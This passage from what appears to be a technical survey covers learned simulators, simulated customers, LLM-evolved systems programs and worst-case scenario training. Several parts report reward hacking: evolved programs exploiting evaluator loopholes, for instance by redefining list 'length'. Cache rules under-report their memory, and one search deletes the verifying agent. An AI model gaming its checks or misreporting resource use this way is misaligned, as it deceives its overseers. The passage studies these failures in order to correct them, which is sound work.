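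Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to which simulators would work. One simulator trained on the six million steps predicted the physics better than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when the original team's policy ran inside it, 39% of runs ended in a fall, compared with none in the released network. Singh then made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little more on physics data. All became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Accuracy tests use recorded commands rather than the ones a policy issues during training.

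Looking only one step ahead can also mislead. A simulator can learn to predict each step from the true previous state or from its own earlier predictions. In Singh's tests, the first method had 10% less error than the second after one step, but twice as much after 100 steps (two seconds). The second method trains the network to work from its own predictions, as it always does in use.

The most useful check that took little compute was to run a trusted policy inside the neural-network simulator and see whether it still followed its commands as it did in the physics simulator. Across 19 simulators, the ranking from this check had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by how well the policies trained in them walked. However, all 19 were the released network or slightly altered copies of it, so the check may measure little more than how much each copy had changed. It also requires a policy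 that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

The audit covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware. Singh built the physics simulator used for the tests, and limited computing power kept policy training short. In the main comparison, even the best policies fell in 31% to 45% of runs.

### What noise can't fix

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy because it only requires changing one number. It helped in Doom, and probably in the customer experiment. It works best against exploits that depend on an exact response, and much less well against a consistent bias.

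Suppose real customers accept a false statement from an agent 20% of the time, while a simulated customer at temperature 1 accepts it 90% of the time and objects otherwise. At temperature 0.1, the simulated customer almost always accepts. At temperature 2, it still accepts 75% of the time. No temperature can bring the rate below 50%, because temperature never changes which of two replies is more likely. A higher temperature might also make a simulated robot stumble at random, but it won't teach the network which movements cause a fall.

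Training with several simulators can reduce the effect of a bias that only one of them has. If a phrase gains an agent 10 points with one customer model and loses 3 points with each of four others, its average effect is −0.4 points, and training will discourage it. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several kinds of language model as customers but leave this to future work. One simulator should be reserved for testing, to detect the kind of decline found with GPT-4.1.

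The simulators have to differ in the right ways, though. Five language models that all agree too readily will still reward an agent for getting false agreement. The released ANYmal network has five outputs, and the training reward falls when they disagree, but the five share 89% of their parameters. At 100 steps, their disagreement ranked predictions well by accuracy but greatly underestimated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated but still far too overconfident. They were all trained on the same recording, which contained no examples of falling.

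### Calibrating a simulated user

A designer can also train the simulated user to respond more like a real one. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason why this matters more in long conversations. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulated user's replies differ from a real user's at turn i, let H be the number of turns, and let R_max be the largest reward per turn. For any fixed policy, the difference between its real and simulated scores is at most

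R_max · Σ (H − i) · δᵢ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

An early error counts for more because it affects every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, so going from five turns to ten raises the upper limit from 15δ to 55δ. The actual difference may be much smaller.

The researchers found that a language model simulating a user from written instructions alone often accepted wrong answers or gave away the solution. They calibrated a seven-billion-parameter model by training it to imitate the user's side of existing conversations. The calibrated model has the correct answer, so it can object when the agent is wrong. They then trained a four-billion-parameter agent in several ways and tested it on document editing and mathematics. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches a target text.

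| Agent's training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Fixed conversation records | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Uncalibrated simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Calibrated simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Further training with the uncalibrated simulated user made the agent worse at editing, while further training with the calibrated one made it better. The mathematics result is less clear, because the 2.2-point difference between the two simulated users is smaller than the 3.4-point spread across three runs with the uncalibrated one.

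Wang and colleagues describe their method as calibration to real human behaviour, but they used conversations in which a larger language model played the user. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small model can become a better training partner by imitating a larger one, but it doesn't test calibration to people. If the larger model is also too agreeable, the smaller one may copy that fault.

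Records of real customers would provide a better test, but they contain only replies to the company's existing staff or software. A new agent may ask questions that nobody in the records answered, and the simulator will have to guess the replies.

### Retraining the simulator where the policy goes

New data from the situations that the policy reaches can correct such guesses. Ha and Schmidhuber outlined a loop that runs the current policy in the real environment, records what happens, retrains the simulator, trains the policy in the improved simulator, and repeats. One round was enough for their simple Doom level. They also suggested rewarding the policy for visiting places where the simulator predicts badly, because those places provide the most useful new data.

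*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* develops this idea into a contest between a simulator and a policy. The policy looks for behaviour whose simulated score differs most from its real score, and the simulator changes to make that largest difference as small as possible:

minimise over simulators: max over policies |real score − simulated score|.

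Searching for this worst policy directly would take a lot of resources. The paper proves that, under a smoothness condition, the largest difference is at most a constant times the largest total prediction error that any policy can accumulate in the real environment. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore search for policies that expose the simulator's errors, using the prediction error at each step as its reward. The designer collects real data with the policies it finds, retrains the simulator and repeats the process.

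In five simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations, such as when a foot hits the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In a pendulum task, the average error over all situations grew because the simulator became more accurate in sensitive situations but less accurate in easier ones. The comparison simulators learned only from the initial data, which contained few sensitive situations, so much of the improvement may come from better data.

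In a second experiment, both methods had a million steps in the task environment. The comparison method collected its data with a policy that sought ordinary reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator. Policies trained with the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible score in all four tasks, while those trained with the comparison method's simulators failed in three.

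The paper's guarantees also require adequate coverage, meaning that there is some number κ such that no policy of interest visits any situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data. If the recordings contain no falls, no κ satisfies this condition for a policy that falls, so a designer would have to collect recordings of falls first.

That requirement makes the remedy harder to use where learned simulators are most attractive. The "real" environments in these experiments were physics simulators, where a fall is harmless. On an actual robot, a policy that seeks out prediction errors could damage the hardware. With customers, a partly trained agent would be trying unusual behaviour on people. A team could begin with a conventional simulator or paid volunteers, but the new data would then describe those substitutes rather than the robot or the customers.

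## AI-written programs scored on fixed workloads

Most of the policies described so far are neural networks, but a policy can also be an ordinary program that a language model improves by rewriting its code. AlphaEvolve produced the job-placement rule in Google's data centres this way. Researchers now use similar systems to improve schedulers, load balancers and other programs that manage computers.

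### How the loop works

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list what a user of AlphaEvolve supplies: a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an *evaluator*, a function that scores programs and that AlphaEvolve can't modify. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, describe the loop that such systems share:

1. Write a prompt containing the problem description and some earlier programs with their scores.
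2. Have a language model write a new program or edit an earlier one.
3. Run the program, usually in a simulator, on a fixed set of workloads and compute its score.
4. Store the program and its score.
5. Choose some of the stored programs, mostly high-scoring ones, for the next prompt.

A *workload* is the work a program has to handle in one run, such as a list of jobs or database transactions. It makes up most of the scenario. The score is the training average Ĵₙ, with the program in place of θ.

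The language model usually stays the same during the search. *From Search to Signal* (2026) describes an exception in which the model also trains on the results.

The search makes far fewer changes than weight training does, but each change is much larger. Cheng and colleagues ran their searches for 70 to 400 rounds, whereas the CoinRun policies trained for 256 million steps. With fewer candidates, it is less likely that one scores well by luck. But a single rewrite can add a whole new rule, and some evaluators return a separate score for each workload, which helps the model find where a special case would raise the score. The model can also reason about how the score is computed, as the agents that fitted a judge's seed in the walking task did.

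Longer programs can overfit more easily. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so under the logarithmic bound in the PEGASUS section, a program ten times as long needs about ten times as many scenarios for the same guarantee. However, people can read a program and look for its assumptions, which is one advantage it has over a network.

### A 45-line program and two replacements

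Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, compared evolved programs with the human-written ones they were meant to replace. One example is Prism, which decides which language models should share which GPUs, the chips that run them. While a model answers requests, it keeps intermediate results in GPU memory. Prism defines the pressure on a GPU as

demand for the models on it / memory left for their intermediate results.

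The evaluator finds the highest pressure on any GPU in each test case and averages these values over the cases. The score is one divided by that average.

The human-written program is 45 lines long. It sorts the models by demand, then places each in turn on the GPU that currently has the lowest pressure among those with enough room.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve, produced a 66-line version. It multiplies each model's demand by its size before sorting. It then chooses the GPU with the lowest value of

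p × (1 + 0.1 × max(0, p − q)),

where p is the pressure that the GPU would have after receiving the model and q is the highest pressure on any other GPU. Neither the size weighting nor the penalty is part of the objective, but both raised the score on the benchmark workloads. When many small models are in heavy demand, the size weighting can place them too late, and the worst GPU ends up under more pressure than with the original program. The penalty can also rule out a GPU that a good overall placement needs to use.

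Another system, Engram, produced a 456-line version with a higher benchmark score. This program tries many orders and placement rules, then repairs each placement by moving or swapping models between GPUs. It keeps a change only if the pressure falls immediately, so it can get stuck when two changes together would lower the pressure but either one alone would raise it.

Both versions are also slower. With M models and G GPUs, the original's running time grows with M × G. The OpenEvolve version checks every other GPU for each GPU it considers, so its running time grows with M × G², and doubling the number of GPUs makes it take four times as long. The Engram version's running time also grows much faster than the original's. A slow placement program can leave an outdated placement in use after demand has changed.

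The evidence that the Engram version makes worse placements is weaker than the evidence that it is slow. The researchers describe worse placements in this example, but their later automated search found no loss of quality in any Engram program. A designer could also prevent such losses with little extra computation by running the original program too and using whichever placement has the lower worst-GPU pressure.

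### Searching for workloads where the original wins

Zhou and colleagues then built a tool to find such failures automatically. It works in five steps:

1. A parser extracts the numbers that shape a workload from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out their valid ranges. For example, every model must fit on one GPU.
2. Four agents, each looking for one type of weakness, alter existing workloads.
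3. The tool runs the original and the evolved program on each new workload and compares the measured results.
4. It records how often each line of the evolved program runs. Workloads that exercise the code in a new way become starting points for further changes. Among similar ones, the tool keeps the one with the largest difference between the programs.
5. It groups failing workloads by the function in which the evolved program did most of its work and counts each group as one weakness.

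The separate agents matter because a single agent that had found one crash tended to produce variations of it. With the same six-hour budget, four simpler methods, including random testing and a single agent, found no losses of solution quality. Those losses often depend on a particular combination of settings, so changing one setting at a time may not reveal them.

The researchers applied the tool to five applications. Besides model placement, these were scheduling database transactions, balancing load inside a language model, sending data between clouds, and reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work. Three systems (OpenEvolve, Engram and AdaEvolve) each evolved a program for every application with two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. That made 30 programs, in which the tool found 49 weaknesses:

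| Type | What happens on at least one valid workload | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | The evolved program exceeds a set multiple of the original's time | 25 |
| Memory | The evolved program exceeds a set multiple of the original's peak memory | 11 |
| Correctness | The evolved program fails and the original doesn't | 7 |
| Solution quality | The evolved program's solution scores lower | 6 |

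All six model-placement programs had at least one weakness. The transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve wrote with GPT-5 had nine, five in running time and four in memory, but the load balancer it wrote with the same model had none.

A count of weaknesses can't show which program is better overall. Two different heuristics will often each win on some workloads, so an evolved program can have a quality weakness and still have the higher average J. The tool searched only for workloads where the original wins, and the researchers don't estimate how common those are in practice.

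### Overfitting and unmeasured costs

Many of the 49 weaknesses come from an error in the reward R, not from overfitting to the benchmark workloads. Running time counted toward the score in only two of the five applications, load balancing and table reordering, and memory counted in none. In the other three, a program that took ten times as long to find a slightly better solution would have scored higher on any set of workloads.

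The transaction scheduler with nine weaknesses is an example. The original program builds one schedule, comparing a few randomly chosen transactions at each position. The evolved program runs several kinds of search and stores every partial schedule it has tried, so its running time and memory use grow quickly with the number of transactions. Adding running time to the score would help only if some test workloads were large enough to make the program noticeably slow.

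Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest how much a limit on running time can affect the result. When they required a transaction scheduler's running time to grow only in proportion to the number of transactions, the search rediscovered the best published method, which the language model had probably seen in training. In a variant without that limit, the search found a scheduler that produced 34% shorter schedules, but the scheduler's running time grew with the square of the number of transactions.

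An evaluator can also mismeasure the resources a program uses. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide which data a cache should keep. Each rule had to report how much memory it used for its own records, and all fifty evolved rules reported too little. They appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, partly because they used more memory than the limit allowed.

Narrow coverage is a better explanation for the crashes and losses of quality. The load-balancing task concerns language models with many specialised parts, called experts. Busy experts get extra copies so that several GPUs can share their work. The original program hands out one copy at a time and recalculates the loads after each. The version that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 lists the busiest experts and hands out a batch of up to 20 copies from that list before recalculating. When the researchers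 asked for 288 copies of only 8 experts, the list had fewer experts than the batch had copies, and the program crashed. The original program handles that case, though few operators would need an average of 36 copies per expert.

The same shortcut can also balance the load badly. Suppose four experts have loads of 90, 10, 10 and 10, and three extra copies are available. The original gives all three to the busiest expert, whose four copies then carry 22.5 each. A program that gives one extra copy to each of the three busiest experts leaves the busiest with two copies carrying 45 each. On a benchmark without such uneven loads, this difference would not show up, but the faster calculation would still raise the score.

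### Penalising programs that fail

Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies with AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. One was to warn the language model about all four types of weakness in its prompt. The other was to run 100 rounds of their search on every new program. If the search found a failing workload, the program got a score of −100, and the language model received the workload as feedback. The table gives the improvement in benchmark score over the human-written program, in per cent:

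| Application | No remedy | Warnings | Penalty and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 50 | 17 | 4 |
| Model placement | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Load balancing | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Table reordering | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Cloud transfers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With warnings alone, the final program for every application still had at least one weakness. With the penalty, the tool found none in the final programs, but three of the four original gains shrank or disappeared.

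The smaller gains don't prove that the original ones came from overfitting, because the rule rejects any program that does worse on even one workload by any of the four measures. An operator might accept slower placement in return for 20% better results, but the rule would still reject that program. The same tool was also used both to select the programs and to conclude that they had no weaknesses, so the failing workloads it found were no longer held-out scenarios. A different search might still find problems.

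The increase in load balancing may partly be luck, because another run of the same search could end with a different program. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty runs.

A less strict approach adds the failing workloads to the scoring set instead of rejecting the program. *RAISE* (2026) does this with progressively harder cases. It aims for good worst-case performance but averages over the cases because the average guides the search more stably. *MOSAIC* (2026) evolves test cases to maximize the difference between two programs.

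### The case for evolved programs

Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit this kind of search because improvements are easy to check: run the program on representative workloads and measure. They tried OpenEvolve on 11 tasks. For jobs that run on cheap cloud machines which may disappear at any moment, it raised savings by an average of 7% over the best published method while meeting every deadline. A load balancer ran in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory, and balanced the load equally well. The model-placement score rose by 18.5%. Most searches took a few hours and cost at most $20. (The paper's summary table gives smaller gains for two tasks, a twofold speed-up in load balancing and a 20% improvement in transaction scheduling.)

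A follow-up by the same project, ADRS (2025), reports a 13-fold speed-up in load balancing and 35% savings in cloud scheduling. The accompanying paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), acknowledges that complex systems are hard to simulate faithfully with little compute.

The proponents also warn about overfitting. In their cloud-machine task, a policy evolved on a single pattern of machine availability did worse on other workloads. They recommend several measures of success, tests designed to make programs fail, and diverse test sets that include unusual cases. Brooker (2025), responding to the paper, agrees and adds that overfitting to benchmarks has been a problem in systems research for decades.

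In the same task, the researchers used 30% of the recorded workloads to guide the search and reported results on the full set. If the full set included that 30%, the reported score is

0.3 × training score + 0.7 × held-out score,

which exceeds the held-out score by 0.3 times the generalisation gap. Reporting the other 70% separately would have removed this bias. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) uses a stricter arrangement. Each agent gets 60 training problems with fixed seeds and exactly 50 full evaluations, may not hard-code solutions, and has no access to the test data.

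Varied tests did not remove every problem. In a task to improve a team of cooperating language models, the problem was again a wrong reward rather than overfitting. The score fell with each failure the evaluator detected, including failures of verification. When the search could change the team's membership, it removed the agent that did the verifying. The team then completed 30% of its programming tasks, down from 40% for the starting version.

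Evidence on how well evolved programs handle new workloads is mixed. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) cites earlier tests in which many evolved programs for packing items into bins worked well only on narrow groups of problems. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports better results, with programs that stayed ahead of those from two other search methods on every set of unseen problems. On a public set of packing problems, its programs used on average 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8% for Best Fit, a standard hand-written rule. Evolved programs don't always overfit, and only tests on new workloads can show which ones do.

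### Lucky scores in a search for probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google faced a related problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), when they used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The probes had to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The team scored about 2,500 designs on a fixed set of labelled requests rather than in a simulator. The search closed about half the gap between the starting design's test error and a perfect result. In a later comparison that weighted the errors differently, the final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design and 2.50% for the team's best hand-designed probe.

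The test results improved less than the search score had suggested. The researchers believe that a large early gain came from "climbing randomness". A probe's score depends partly on the random weights it starts training with, so the search kept some designs because of a lucky training run. With one run each, the best of 2,500 equally good designs would score about 3.5 standard deviations too high, and averaging nine runs per design would reduce that to about 1.2.

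The team therefore trained each design with several seeds. It also recommends tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise and starting with a small search. If the held-out results lag behind the optimised score, the designers should find out why before running a larger search.

Bäuerle and colleagues saw similar problems when 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Scores sometimes crept up by chance without real progress. Programs also exploited loopholes, although AlphaEvolve couldn't edit the evaluator and another language model had checked each set-up for known loopholes. One program defined a new type of list in which "length" had a different meaning. The mathematicians often ran a short experiment first, looked at what the best programs had produced, and corrected the evaluator before starting a longer experiment.

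## Training on rare and worst-case scenarios

A generator that can produce a rare event will still seldom do so. If the event occurs in a share p of all scenarios, at least one of n random scenarios contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An event with probability p = 0.001 per scenario has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 scenarios and a 95% chance in 3,000. A single appearance gives a policy little to learn from. For a 95% chance of at least ten appearances, a designer needs about 15,700 scenarios.

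Suppose an unprepared policy loses 100 points when the event occurs, and preparing for it lowers the reward by 0.05 points in every scenario. The unprepared policy loses 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points on average, so preparing is better. But 37% of training sets with 1,000 scenarios don't contain the event, and training on one of those will favour the unprepared policy. If preparing lowered the reward by 0.2 points instead, the unprepared policy would have the better average even over all scenarios. More samples wouldn't change that, so a designer who still wanted a prepared policy would have to optimise something other than the average.

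One remedy is to add stress scenarios to the training set, such as days on which a server fails, but these scenarios need to keep changing. If 100,000 of a million training runs use the same twenty days, the policy plays each day 5,000 times and can learn when each failure comes, as the clock rule did with the jobs of seed 7. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar warning about training against an opponent whose behaviour never changes.

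### Training on the worst runs

EPOpt, the method that did well on Muratore and colleagues' laboratory machines, keeps drawing random simulators but learns only from the runs that go badly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, describe each round of training:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters and run the policy once with each.
2. Find the score q that separates the worst share ε of the runs from the rest.
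3. Update the policy using only the runs that scored q or less. With ε = 0.1, that is 24 runs.

This approximately maximises the *conditional value at risk*,

E[R(θ, ξ) | R(θ, ξ) ≤ q],

the average score in the worst share ε of cases. Setting ε = 1 gives the ordinary average.

The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, varying its mass, ground friction and two properties of its joints. Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable, because the policy saw too few good runs to learn from. The first 100 of the 200 rounds therefore used every run. The researchers then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values:

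| Training | Mean score | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Random simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Random simulators, worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Random simulators, worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Random simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

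Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean score. Learning from only the worst 10% of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Using the worst 5% gave lower scores on all three measures, possibly because 12 runs are too few for a reliable update.

EPOpt gives rare failures more weight but doesn't produce more of them. An event with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 21% of rounds. When it does appear and the policy fails, that failure makes up 1/24 of the update instead of 1/240.

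### An opponent that pushes the robot

A second neural network can look for trouble more actively. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the method of Pinto and colleagues, an opponent applies forces to a simulated robot and earns the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between two phases. The robot's policy learns for a while against a fixed opponent, then the opponent learns against a fixed policy. The aim is to find

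max over policies, min over opponents, of E[R].

The researchers chose forces because many simulator errors act like them. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. The opponent's forces can therefore reproduce some errors that nobody listed as parameters, but not others, such as a faulty camera.

The opponents learned sensible tactics. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the opponent pushed the pole further over when it was already leaning. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the opponent pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling.

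Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with and without an opponent. In tests without disturbances, the best policy trained against an opponent scored 5,444 on a running task, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy. On a walking task, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. The best policies were about equal on the other three tasks. Training with an opponent also helped when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the ground's friction. That is better evidence of robustness than their test against newly trained opponents, because those opponents resembled the ones used in training.

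The designer has to limit the opponent's strength. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an opponent twist the joints of a hopping robot and raised the opponent's limit from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength. At full strength the opponent made the task impossible, and the policy's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

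Even a fair limit on the opponent may not keep training stable, because the opponent can learn faster than the policy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by scoring the opponent on the harm it causes divided by the total squared force it uses, so it gains little from using large forces. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an opponent disturbed a simulated car's steering and acceleration. Under these disturbances, policies trained with Pinto and colleagues' method earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. Policies failed less often when the opponent they trained against had a reward that was not simply the negative of theirs.

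### Choosing levels by regret

An opponent that designs whole levels has an even easier way to win, which is to build a maze with no route to the goal. *Regret* removes this incentive. It is the difference between the best score that any policy could get in a scenario and the score of the current policy:

regret(θ, ξ) = max R(θ′, ξ) − R(θ, ξ), with the maximum over all policies θ′.

Suppose a policy scores 0.9 in an easy maze where 1.0 is possible, 0.1 in a hard maze where 0.8 is possible, and 0 in a maze with no route. The policy scores lowest in the impossible maze, but its regrets are 0.1, 0.7 and 0, so training should focus on the hard maze.

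Nobody knows the best possible score in advance. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second player:

1. A designer network places the start, the goal and the walls.
2. The policy and the second player each attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second player's best score minus the policy's average score.
4. Training rewards the designer and the second player for raising this number, and the policy for lowering it.

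Faster solutions earn more reward, so the designer gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the second player can solve and the policy can't. As the policy improves, the mazes get harder.

The researchers tested the policies on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED policies succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for policies trained against a designer rewarded only for low scores and 0% for policies trained on random mazes. In a harder one, Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the second player and the designer jointly respond as well as they can, the policy provably has the smallest possible worst-case regret. But training may never reach that equilibrium, and a level that neither player solves has an estimated regret of zero even if a better player could solve it.

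Prioritized Level Replay needs neither a designer network nor a second player. It draws levels from an ordinary random generator and stores those that seem most useful for learning. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) measures usefulness by how wrong the critic's predictions are. At each step the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and V is the critic's estimate of future reward before and after the step. A level's score is the average size of such errors, combined over several steps. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the method also favours levels it hasn't played recently. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of replaying a level as

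(1 − ρ) × (probability based on score) + ρ × (probability based on time since last play).

A random generator rarely produces a complex maze, so ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), edits the levels it replays and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. Complexity can then build up over many small changes. ACCEL trains a single policy and needs only one desktop graphics card.

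These estimates of regret can be poor. *No Regrets* (2024) compared methods on a robot-navigation task by their success rates on the levels where each did worst. All had similar success rates across all levels, but a method that favoured levels the policy solves only some of the time did better on the worst ones. Choosing levels by true regret worked about as well when the researchers supplied only solvable levels. The paper therefore attributes the weak results of regret-based methods to the estimates.

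### Wrong odds for hidden events

Even exact regret can be misleading when results depend on luck. On seed 7, the clock rule beat the sensible dispatcher by 6.9 minutes per job, so the sensible dispatcher's regret is at least that large. But the queue lengths gave no sign that twenty tiny jobs were coming. A method that selects scenarios by regret would keep replaying that day, and the policy being trained would learn to act as if such days were likely.

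*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) objects that choosing scenarios by outcome can mislead a policy about how common they are. For example, a self-driving car can't see black ice, so if training selects icy roads because they are difficult, the policy may learn that ice is common and drive slowly in good weather.

The researchers' simplest example is a game in which the player must eat the right fruit, with no clue which one it is. The apple is right in 70% of levels and is worth 3 points, while the banana is right in 30% and is worth 10. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. If selection raised the apple's share of training levels above 10/13, or about 77%, the apple would become the better choice in training, although the banana would still earn more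 on average in the real game.

Selection does no such harm when the policy can see what has been selected. By Bayes' rule,

P(hidden fact | what the policy has seen) ∝ P(hidden fact) × P(what the policy has seen | hidden fact).

Selection changes the first factor on the right. If the second factor is already decisive, as when snow visibly covers the road, this change doesn't affect the best action.

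In the fruit game, the player must first get through up to eight rooms with locked doors. Random levels were too hard to learn from, and agents trained on them stopped improving at an average score of about 1. Uncorrected level replay did worst, because the apple's share in the selected levels kept changing, and the better choice of fruit changed with it. The corrected method still chose the rooms but always drew the fruit at its true odds.

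That simple remedy is less useful for ice, which affects the whole drive, because drawing ice at its true odds leaves little practice on icy roads. Jiang and colleagues' full correction, called SAMPLR, lets the method choose icy tracks but changes what the policy learns from them. At each step:

1. Work out how likely ice is, given its true odds and everything the car has experienced so far.
2. Copy the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator, and redraw the ice there with those probabilities.
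3. Apply the policy's action in the second simulator, and train on the reward and next state that result.
4. Continue the drive on the original icy track.

The policy thus gets into the unusual situations that ice creates, but it learns from what would normally happen next. The researchers trained policies on tracks where about 6% of the surface was icy on average, then tested them on longer Formula 1 tracks. The table gives average scores over ten training runs:

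| Ice in the test | Random tracks | Uncorrected replay | Replay, ice at true odds | Replay, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The full correction barely reduced performance in ordinary conditions and helped most on very icy tracks. Uncorrected replay performed worst in all conditions. The policy encountered less ice with it than with random sampling, probably because dry tracks allow higher scores and so leave more room for regret. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess, so designers should measure how often hidden events occur in the scenarios their method selects.

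Jiang and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of ice because they had written the generator. A designer would have to estimate it for real roads. EPOpt also over-represents bad luck, but does so intentionally, because the designer wants good scores in the worst cases.

### Harder driving scenarios

Most recorded driving is uneventful. In a random sample from the self-driving company Waymo, the car was the only moving road user about half the time. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training should concentrate on the more eventful driving. They split more than 14,000 hours of driving into ten-second segments. A separate network rated each segment's difficulty by predicting whether Waymo's other driving programs would crash or nearly crash there in simulation.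 Because the ratings didn't depend on the policy being trained, they weren't affected by chance variation in that policy's results from run to run.

The policy learned to imitate recorded driving, with no hand-written reward, so this is evidence about choosing scenarios, not about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained ten copies of each version for the same number of steps and tested them on 20,000 random segments. A policy failed a segment if it collided, left the road or left the route. Progress is the distance it covered along the route relative to the distance the recorded driver covered.

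| Training segments | Collisions (%) | Any failure (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 | 3.66 | 79.4 |
| Mix, with 57% from the hardest tenth | 1.17 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| Mix, with the hardest tenth's share rising from 10% to 36% | 1.25 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

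Training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no measurable difference. Training on hard segments reduced collisions, but policies trained only on the hardest tenth did no better, and sometimes worse, than the random-sample version on easy segments. They also made less progress, which would fit with having learned to see danger too often, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The version that started with an even mix and gradually added harder segments had the fewest failures of those in the table.

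Bronstein and colleagues also tried a standard correction for selection, which gives each segment the weight p/q, where p is its group's share of real driving and q is the group's share of training. In one version, they selected segments by the policy's current errors, and at least 75% came from the hardest tenth. The collision rate was 1.06% without the correction and 1.99% with the full correction, which was worse than random sampling. Noise may be the reason, because the correction gives each hard segment a weight of about 0.13 and each of the others about 3.6 on average, so a few easy segments can dominate an update. SAMPLR avoids such large weights by redrawing outcomes instead of reweighting them.

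In all these tests, the other cars replayed their recorded movements and never reacted to the policy. The researchers therefore ran another test in which a second policy drove some of the other vehicles, using segments with at least eight vehicles it could control. The 57% version still had a lower collision rate than the policy trained on a random tenth (1.16% against 1.47%), but it made less progress (75.5% against 84.6%). The researchers couldn't explain the difference in progress. The segments were also busier, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reactive traffic.

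### Starting one step from a rule violation

A designer can also start the policy in a rare situation instead of waiting for it to arise. LOGIGEN, the system for training customer-service agents, does this with business rules. If a rule sets a maximum of N, the database starts at N − 1, so a customer limited to five bookings on a trip would already have four. For other rules, the database starts one valid action away from a state that would trigger a violation. It rejects any change that breaks a rule, and the training algorithm penalises that step.

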